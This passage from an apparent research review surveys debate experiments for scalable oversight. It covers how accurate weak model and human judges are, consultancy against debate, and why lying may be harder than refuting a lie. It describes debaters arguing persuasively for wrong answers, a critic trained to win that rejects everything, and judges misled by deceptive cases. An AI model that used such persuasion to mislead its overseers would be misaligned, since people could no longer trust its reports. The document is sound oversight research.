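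In open consultancy, a single model chooses which answer to argue for, and the judge benefits because the model usually chooses correctly. Training can remove that advantage. In the DeepMind team's one-speech format, training eventually made the solver choose correctly less often, while the judge became worse at catching its mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues' sceptical judge did not become less accurate, but their consultants argued for fixed answers and received modest training.

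Judge accuracy may also be the wrong measure of success for debate training. The DeepMind team would keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model, and Wells and colleagues' solver improved while its judge got worse. Developers might accept a worse judge in exchange for a better solver on tasks with an answer key, where they can check that the solver is improving. On tasks without an answer key, the judge's verdicts may be their main evidence of progress, and that evidence is no longer good if the judge has become unreliable.

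## How much does a stronger judge help, and can a judge be too weak?

A more capable judge usually picks the right answer more often, but it doesn't necessarily gain more from a debate. Some model judges were too weak to use the arguments, while others were so close to the debaters in ability that they had little to learn from them.

### Three judges reading the same debates

In the QuALITY tournament that Khan and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength. Stronger judges also gave debaters a wider range of ratings. A judge that picked winners at random would give every debater a 50% win rate, and therefore the same rating, so a wide range suggests that the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

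Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the available help a judge has used. For that, Khan and colleagues report performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the two baselines that a protocol closes:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (fully informed accuracy − unaided accuracy).

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debate reached 75.6% accuracy, recovering about 60% of the gap between 48% and 92.5%. Consultancy reached 54%, recovering about 13%. With more capable judges, debate recovered more of the gap and consultancy recovered less.

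Consultancy's share fell even though better judges were slightly more accurate in consultancy, because their accuracy after reading the story improved much more, which made the denominator larger. A weaker judge that matched GPT-4-Turbo's 48% unaided and 54% in consultancy, but scored only 75% with the story, would have recovered 22% of its gap, more than GPT-4-Turbo did. The measure also can't be used on tasks without a hidden text, because the unaided judge already sees everything and the denominator is therefore zero.

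Longer debates were harder for weak judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up for as many as six rounds.

### Several votes, worked examples and panels

Researchers can also try to improve a judge without replacing the model, for example by taking the majority of several verdicts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this added four points to accuracy in debate and nothing in consultancy. Using more than three votes brought no further gain.

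Khan and colleagues report that voting removed 19% of the judge's errors, which implies that accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. If each vote had an independent 79% chance of being right on every question, a majority of three would be right 89% of the time (3 × 0.79² − 2 × 0.79³). The actual gain was less than half of that, so most of the mistakes must have come from debates that misled the judge repeatedly.

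Including two to four judged debates in the prompt as examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, by about six points, but made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people, with only the correct answer as the target, improved it to about the level of Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate, perhaps because it learned to sound like a careful judge without weighing the arguments any better.

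*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven model judges that either voted separately or discussed the question. Neither method significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. Discussion could also spread mistakes. In panels made up of one kind of model, outnumbered judges who started with the correct belief often gave it up, and they switched more often than outnumbered judges who started with the wrong belief. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

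### Too weak, or too close to the debaters

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared four judges on debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters chose the best of four drafts for each argument. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its unaided accuracy.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Closed tasks (no hidden text) |
|---|---|---|
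| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. They also think that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters on closed tasks, so its result there provides little evidence about oversight. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, and conclude that debate helped these two slightly or not at all on closed tasks.

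Even the small benefit is uncertain. A p-value of 0.037 means that a difference this large would turn up about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. With four judges, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is up to about 15%. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The result for Gemma 7B suggests that reading a text and weighing arguments about it are different skills. On the tasks with a hidden text, all four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they could read the text themselves. Gemma 7B could therefore find answers in an article, but it gained nothing when two stronger models quoted the article and argued about it.

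Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges then rely on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Adding six worked examples to the prompt had no significant effect, unlike in the QuALITY experiments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models have had much more practice answering questions than judging debates, and that limited fine-tuning might correct this.

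### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to judge GPT-4o

The forum study of GPT-4o debaters, described earlier, tested this suggestion with models from 2024. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option for each question, and the debaters argued over that option and the correct one, with no text hidden from the judge.

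With GPT-4o debaters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges fine-tuned on debates were both about six percentage points more accurate than "blind" copies fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without the debates. The blind copies control for anything a judge could learn from the questions alone.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the blind judge, whichever model was debating, though this comparison is a little unfair because only the blind judge had been trained. The six-point gain comes from comparing two trained judges, so it is good evidence that a weak judge can learn to use debates on closed tasks.

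It is less clear that better debaters also made the trained judge more accurate. A commenter pointed out that the judge had been trained on debates by GPT-4o, so its accuracy might fall with weaker debaters simply because their style differed from that of its training data. The author expected that training a separate judge for each debater would produce roughly the same graph, but didn't report doing this.

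### Five pairings from 2026

Elasky and colleagues published a larger study of weak judges in May 2026, with newer models and harder tasks. The debaters worked on 976 programming problems or 120 grid puzzles. In consultancy, a model wrote a solution and defended it over two rounds. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, first said whether it agreed with the solution, and then both spoke for two rounds. The judge decided whether the solution was correct.

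As an earlier section explained, the study's measure, macro-F1, averages two scores, one for each verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"). Each score is

F1 = 2H / (2H + E),

where H is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict and E is the judge's total number of mistakes. The next table shows how this works for the pairing of Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge. The numbers, per 1,000 solutions, are approximate and follow from the published error rates. The last row is an imaginary judge that accepts everything.

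| | Right solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 702 | 35 | 160 | 103 | 80.5% | 70% |
| Debate | 703 | 34 | 87 | 176 | 87.9% | 83% |
| Accept everything | 737 | 0 | 263 | 0 | 73.7% | 42% |

Macro-F1 gives a very low score to the judge that accepts everything, as intended, but it also makes gains look larger than accuracy would. Here macro-F1 rises by almost 14 points while accuracy rises by about 7, and nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from rejecting more wrong solutions.

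Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | About 19 | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | About 16 | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
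| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | About 12 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | About −6 | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | About 1 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains and the critic's lead are measured in points of macro-F1. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The estimates for the two puzzle pairings are the least certain, because there were only 120 puzzles. Both 95% confidence intervals start at about 6 points, and they extend to 23 points in one pairing and 26 in the other. In the two pairings without a clear gain, there could still be a benefit of up to 3 to 5 points.

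### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They compare how accurately the critic decides whether to agree with a solution and how accurately the judge rules when it sees only the solution. The critic's lead, recalculated in the table from the published error rates, is large in the three pairings where debate helped and close to zero or negative in the other two. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as only slightly worse than its judge, but by their error rates it is about six points worse.

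The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help, so this advantage isn't enough on its own. The judge may be good at checking solutions too, in which case the critic has little to add.

The second condition is that the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a test case. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts where the judge had done such work. gpt-oss-20B did far less checking once a critic joined the discussion.

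One transcript illustrates the difference. A program had to build a tree with n points and a given total. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it mostly repeated the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up its own test, with n = 3 and a total of 3, and found the mistake.

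In the second transcript, a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed the right answer. The program contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Checking can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In another debate, both debaters endorsed a correct program, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it because of a bug that didn't exist. The line above the supposed error made the bug impossible.

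Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether both are necessary or whether one would be enough. A judge might even stop checking because the critic's objections are rarely useful, which would make the second condition partly a result of the first. The measurements of checking also rely on Claude Opus's labels, which nobody compared with a human reader's. Labeling errors could hardly explain a drop from 82% to 31%, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

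### Replacing the judge and keeping the debates

The same study contains the most direct test of a stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which had also produced the programming debates being judged. The transcripts stayed the same. They also tried a simpler judge prompt that left out the instructions to distrust the solver's defence and construct an independent check. The table gives macro-F1.

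| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

The stronger judge did much better in consultancy but no better in debate. The gain from debate shrank because the judge needed the critic less. About half of the original 14-point gain also depended on a prompt that made the smaller judge worse in consultancy. But simplifying the prompt doesn't help every judge. It made gpt-oss-20B less accurate, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

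Debate stayed at about 84% apparently because the judges largely adopted the view of the critic, whose own decisions had a macro-F1 of about 86%. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' scores were within three points of their critics' scores. A better judge could therefore add little unless it could also spot the critic's mistakes. The judges' reliance on the critic also explains why practically all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than the later speeches.

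A second advocate for the solver's side did not help the judge as much as a critic did. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger pairing of Qwen models showed no clear improvement and the smaller pairing did worse.

The flat line contrasts with the QuALITY results, where stronger judges were more accurate in debate. The two debaters in QuALITY always had to defend opposite answers, so the judge had to work out which side had the better case and couldn't just follow a critic that was free to give its own assessment. Stronger judges were better at comparing the two cases.

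Following the critic is also safe only while the critic's objective is to be right. An earlier section described a critic that was trained to win and learned to call every solution wrong. A judge that had learned to trust such a critic would reject correct solutions too.

### Letting the experts settle it

If a weak judge can't decide between two arguments, the debaters could try to reach agreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on questions from three expert-level sets where two models had independently chosen different answers, one of them correct. In debate, each model had to keep its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific claim on which they differed, and after each turn could keep their answer or adopt the other's. Both protocols lasted up to five turns.

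The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, two small models that could answer only about 20% of these questions alone. They were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. They did worse after debate than after two experts argued without seeing each other's case, when they were right 57.0% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges on each set of questions by their accuracy without help. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups.

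A short calculation shows why the order might reverse. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right side in an unresolved dispute, t the share of agreements in which the experts settle on the right answer, and d the share of questions on which they still disagree at the end. If the judge accepts every agreed answer, then

accuracy after debate = q

accuracy after disagreement resolution = (1 − d) × t + d × q.

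The difference is (1 − d) × (t − q), so cooperation does better whenever the experts agree on the truth more often than the judge could have picked it out. As the judge gets better at comparing arguments, q rises, and debate becomes the better choice once q exceeds t. Jiang and colleagues' data fit the assumption about the judge, since GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experts still disagreed on no more than 4% of questions.

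The judge therefore also did almost nothing to resolve disagreements. Its accuracy was essentially the experts' accuracy after talking to each other, slightly lower than if it had always followed the better expert (64.6%). Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. If the experts agreed on a falsehood, whether by mistake or by design, a judge like this would accept it.

The ranking of judges is also uncertain. It rests on one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges' unaided scores hardly differed with the other pair. Even with the first pair, GPT-4o mini scored 24.6% unaided and Gemma 3 4B 26.2% on the 126 questions from GPQA, a difference of two questions. Gemma, the slightly stronger judge, gained 15.9 points from cooperation there and GPT-4o mini gained 3.6, the opposite of the overall trend. The reversal makes sense in theory, but the experiment is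 only weak evidence for it.

### Three different ways to be a strong judge

Researchers call a judge "weak" for at least three reasons: it can't answer many of the questions on its own, it is much less capable than the debaters, or it is bad at deciding which argument is better. These weaknesses often occur together because larger models tend to be better at everything, but the experiments include several cases where a judge has one without the others.

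A judge's solving ability is by itself a poor guide to whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet debate improved its verdicts by 14 points. Qwen3-4B solved about half of the programming problems and gained nothing from debate. These solve rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks were different. Among the three programming pairings, only the judge with the best solve rate benefited.

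The gap between debater and judge, at least as measured by solve rates, doesn't predict the gain from debate either. On the programming problems, the gap was 8.5 points in the pairing where debate helped, and 8.7 and 13.2 points in the two where it didn't. The gain depended instead on the critic's lead over the judge in recognising wrong solutions, which solve rates don't measure.

In the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Both judges were right about 85% of the time beforehand. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%. Since they started at about the same accuracy and faced the same debater, the difference may come from how they handled the arguments. It may also be due to chance, since the p-values were 0.044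 and 0.068 and the study included more than 40 experiments with model judges.

Jiang and colleagues treat two of these qualities as one in their theory. They assume that q, the chance of picking the right side in a dispute, is 50% for a judge with no ability to solve the task and rises with that ability. But a judge can be poor at solving a task and still use arguments about it well, as Gemini 3 Flash did. A judge can also do worse than guessing. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer in only 35% of debates with one pair of experts and 33% with the other, while picking one of the two answers at random would have given about 50%.

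Fine-tuning on debates is the clearest way to improve judging skill while leaving the model's knowledge largely unchanged. The forum study did this and gave both judges the same questions. Other changes affect more than one of the three qualities at once. The DeepMind team weakened their judge during training by turning off its hidden reasoning, which probably made it worse at both solving the problems and following the debate. A larger judge model also tends to know more, be closer to the debaters in ability and weigh arguments better, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy alone which of these caused it.

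Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test debate on a small set of tasks with known answers before using it on the rest. The test should compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone, and examine whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Such a test takes little effort, but it needs tasks similar to the ones the developers care about, and they may have no answer key for those.

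## Do human judges follow the same pattern as model judges?

Most of the results so far come from model judges, which cost less than people and can judge the same story repeatedly. On QuALITY, human judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and less accurate when the debaters were clearly weaker. But there is much less evidence on how debater strength affects human judges, and they responded differently from model judges in several ways.

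### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through a crowdwork company at $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges practised on 24 easier questions and learned the correct answer after each one. In the second, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The team then kept 21 judges and dropped those who agreed least with the others or explained their verdicts poorly. The team ignored accuracy on purpose, because in real oversight nobody would have an answer key for picking good judges. (A later check showed that accuracy would have ranked the judges in much the same way.)

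The main test began in December 2023 and produced 953 judgements on 47 questions. All debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. In some sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could question the models between rounds. The table compares the human judges with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

| Protocol | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
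| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or asked questions (p = 0.048). The protocols rank in the same order for human and model judges, but consultancy helped people far more. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who had read the story would score about 92.5% on similar questions. On that estimate, consultancy closed about 55% of the accuracy gap between unaided and fully informed people, compared with 13% for GPT-4-Turbo. Debate closed about 86% of the gap for people and about 63% for GPT-4-Turbo. These percentages are rough because the unaided judges answered a different set of 24 questions.

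People also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, while people judging debates were somewhat underconfident. Khan and colleagues found that people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Combining the verdicts of up to six people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%, while repeated votes by GPT-4-Turbo added only four points. The comparison favours people because each person read a newly generated debate on the question, while the model voted repeatedly on the same transcript. Pooling the human verdicts therefore reduced the effect of poor debates as well as poor judging.

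### Two weaker debaters

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues directly tested how debater strength affects human judges. They collected 519 judgements on 32 new questions, with Claude 2.1 (best-of-4) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (best-of-16) as the debaters. Model judges had rated these debaters at 79 and −60, against 141 for the debater in the main test. People were less accurate with both debaters than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy after reading a finished debate ranged from 86% to 92%.

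So far this matches the rising line from the tournament. But people did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, which were 139 rating points apart. The stronger of the two, Claude 2.1, was only 62 points behind the main debater, GPT-4-Turbo. If human accuracy rose steadily with the ratings, it should have differed more than twice as much between the two weaker debaters as between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

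The debates alone can't establish that. Accuracy in self-play depends on a debater's correct-answer advantage, so two debaters could differ in persuasiveness and still leave judges equally accurate. The consultancies are better evidence. Using c and w as before, for how often judges believe correct and incorrect consultants, the difference between judge accuracy with correct consultants and with incorrect ones is

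c − (1 − w) = 2 × win rate − 1.

This difference was smaller for both weaker models than for GPT-4-Turbo, so people found them less persuasive. The two models' results were again very similar, but the models could still differ moderately without it showing in a sample this size. If the 519 judgements were split evenly between the two models and the two protocols, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two figures would have a standard error of about 5 points.

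It is also unclear whether optimising a given debater model helps human judges. Before the main test, the team ran seven smaller experiments with people, starting with plain GPT-4 and later adding best-of-N and critiques. Human accuracy was at least 86% with these debaters and 88% with the most heavily optimised ones in the main test. The questions and prompts changed between experiments, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that human accuracy rises with debater strength comes from switching to a different base model, whereas model judges' accuracy also rose among versions of the same model.

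### Room for better debaters

Human judges' mistakes suggest how stronger debaters could help. In 67% of mistaken debate verdicts, the debater arguing for the correct answer used evidence poorly. In these cases, the story often contained a passage that would have proved the answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater missed it or repeated a quotation it had already used. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

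Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so preventing every mistake of this kind would raise accuracy from 88% to about 96% at most. The gain would probably be smaller, because a mistaken verdict could have several causes and a stronger incorrect debater would also choose better quotations. Some mistakes had little to do with the debaters' skill. The judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the mistaken verdicts, and the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26%.

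### Skilled people and GPT-4 as debaters

Michael and colleagues varied skill differently, by comparing human debaters with GPT-4. Between February and August 2023, 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges decided when to end a session. The table shows how accurate the judges were and how much the debaters and consultants quoted.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quoted characters per round | Quoted text that was repeated |
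|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 26% |

When human experts argued, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, there was no significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's weakness in both roles. As a debater, it gave the judge little new evidence and seldom engaged with its opponent's points, which lowered accuracy in debate. As a consultant, it was a poor liar, as described earlier, which raised accuracy in consultancy.

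Accuracy also hides how little some judges gained. Judges received a score of

log2(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who answers 50% at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings. By this measure, those judges would have done better to give up at the start. The score can be this low despite 80% accuracy because it punishes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, before any penalty for extra rounds.

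The pattern is consistent with skill helping judges in debate and hurting them in consultancy, but neither change from GPT-4 to human experts was statistically significant. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, since GPT-4 was added only in July and the pool of participants changed over time.

The first pilot experiment by Khan and colleagues complicates the explanation further. It also used a long-context version of GPT-4 without best-of-N, yet debate beat consultancy. Better prompts or different judges may have made up for the model's weaknesses. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tuned their prompts enough. Debate may also have benefited from longer transcripts, since the pilot had no word limits.

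### Judges who start with a belief

QuALITY judges begin with no opinion about the story, which is unusual in real disputes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges who already leaned one way. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. For example, one claim was that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded research and gave up.

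Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist at all. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific claims, read three rounds of argument, and chose again. All debaters and consultants were Claude Opus 4.5. There was no hidden text and no program to check quotations. The 507 participants each saw only one debate or consultancy.

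| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People with a true general belief | Debate | 62% | 70% |
| People with a false general belief | Debate | 20% | 44% |
| People, all | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, told to hold the false belief | Debate | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
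| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false belief | Debate | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |

People who read debates became significantly more accurate (p = 0.028), though the gain was not significant in either belief group separately. The gain is partly due to the debate group happening to start low, ten points behind the consultancy group before reading anything. Chance could explain the difference between the final accuracies, 58% and 49%.

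After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong changed their minds, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right did. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who started out wrong and 18 of the 41 who started out right changed theirs. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. People were at least as willing to change their minds after consultancy, but they moved away from the truth about as often as towards it. They also became more confident, from 57% to 73% on average, without becoming more accurate.

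Even after debate, people were far less accurate than on QuALITY. These participants had no training as judges, and they had no verified quotations, so they had to decide which model's version of the facts to trust. In another condition, the researchers asked participants about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was again 58%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

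The models already knew most of the facts, so debate had less to correct. To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 then became even less accurate after debate, while people with a false belief improved by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% under the same instructions, so we can't conclude that people are simply more open to correction than models. The prompt told models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may depend on how each model resolves that conflict.

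### Voting and discussion

The same study tested whether groups of people judge better than individuals. The researchers sorted 216 participants into groups of three who had read debates about the same claim, and took each group's majority vote. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. The same people gained only about 13 percentage points individually.

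Discussion did not clearly improve the human judges' accuracy further. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63% after the debate and 62% after a discussion of up to ten minutes, while confidence rose by five points. When people instead discussed the claim with two models, one assigned to each side, their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion had mixed effects on model judges. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges with various models and assigned personas, discussion raised individual judges' accuracy from 58% to 64%.

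### When people know the model's answer

In debate, judges don't know which answer the model would give if asked directly, but in practice an evaluator often sees that answer first. *Confirmation bias* examined the second situation in two studies, using questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and participants got 72 of those 192 questions right. These figures imply that participants agreed with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself argued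 for the correct answer during the conversation, so those successes were not really the participants' own.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate when the model was wrong. This finding is exploratory, though it resembles Kenton and colleagues' finding that model judges caught more of a model's wrong choices when another copy of the model argued against them.

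The second study gave 106 people far more time. They answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4's own answers were 75% correct. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

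### What a model judge can stand in for

Model judges seem good enough for a first comparison of protocols on tasks with a hidden text. Debate, consultancy and unaided judging ranked in the same order of accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo and for people on QuALITY, and both did worse with clearly weaker debaters. But a protocol that fails with model judges may still work with people. GPT-4-Turbo was close to chance in consultancies where people were right 78% of the time.

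Ratings from model judges are a poor guide to which of two similar debaters would help people more. A developer who selects debaters by those ratings may favor persuasiveness that works only on models. Model judges are also poor substitutes for people when the judge's ignorance matters. On the science claims, GPT-5.2 was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, and instructing a model to treat a false claim as true does not make it equivalent to a person who believes the claim.

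The existing human experiments also can't settle how accuracy changes with debater strength. Few studies have had people judge debaters of different strengths. The two described here both used QuALITY and models from 2024 or earlier, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a single debater throughout. Cost is one obstacle. Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of judging, or over $35,000 in wages at their hourly rate. In a direct test, people would judge matches between different current models, and researchers would fit ratings to their verdicts. The researchers would then measure the judges' accuracy on new questions when each model debates a copy of itself. The same people should also judge some debates without a hidden text, where even model judges have shown little or no gain from stronger debaters.

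## Why would arguing for the truth get easier with skill, and when might it stop?

Experiments can only measure existing debaters. We can expect judge accuracy to keep rising with stronger ones only if we have a reason to think that skill helps the side with the correct answer more than the other side. Irving and colleagues offered one in 2018, when they claimed that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since proved versions of this claim for some kinds of argument, but they have also found lies that even a very skilled opponent may be unable to refute.

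### Why one flaw is enough

A liar has to defend every part of a false case, because the opponent only has to expose one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob challenges her, so she has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits only one number remains, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

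Suppose exactly one half is wrong at each split, and Bob picks it with probability s. If he ever picks the other half, Alice is defending a true count and wins, so Bob catches the lie over 20 splits with probability s^20.

| Chance of picking the wrong count at each split | Chance of catching the lie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

In this game, a modest improvement in Bob's skill makes Alice's lie much harder to sustain. With optimal play, Bob never picks the wrong half, so lying always fails. Irving and colleagues prove a general version for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a fast judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

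If the claim is right, the rating advantage of arguing for the correct answer should keep growing as debaters approach optimal play. An advantage of about 800 points corresponds to 99% accuracy, and 1,200 points to 99.9%. With a fallible judge, the advantage would level off sooner. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the two debaters took turns choosing. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both chose their pixels with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move, so they played close to optimally.

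The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with the debaters' pixels. The second figure corresponds to an advantage of about 360 points. In these debates, the liar had to name a specific wrong digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, so how much harder it is to lie depends on the rules as well as on the debaters.

### An endpoint is not a trend

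The theorem describes an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. It doesn't cover debaters who are still improving toward that point. The correct-answer advantage could shrink over some range of skill and still be large at equilibrium. It could also grow over the roughly 400 rating points that Khan and colleagues measured on QuALITY, then shrink beyond them.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could go wrong near an equilibrium. Once both debaters are honest, neither practices exposing lies, so they may forget how, and a debater that returns to lying would then win for a while.

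*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, adds that the claim may not hold for statements that are hard to fact-check, and that people may misjudge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception. QuALITY hardly tests the first concern, because a program verifies the quotations.

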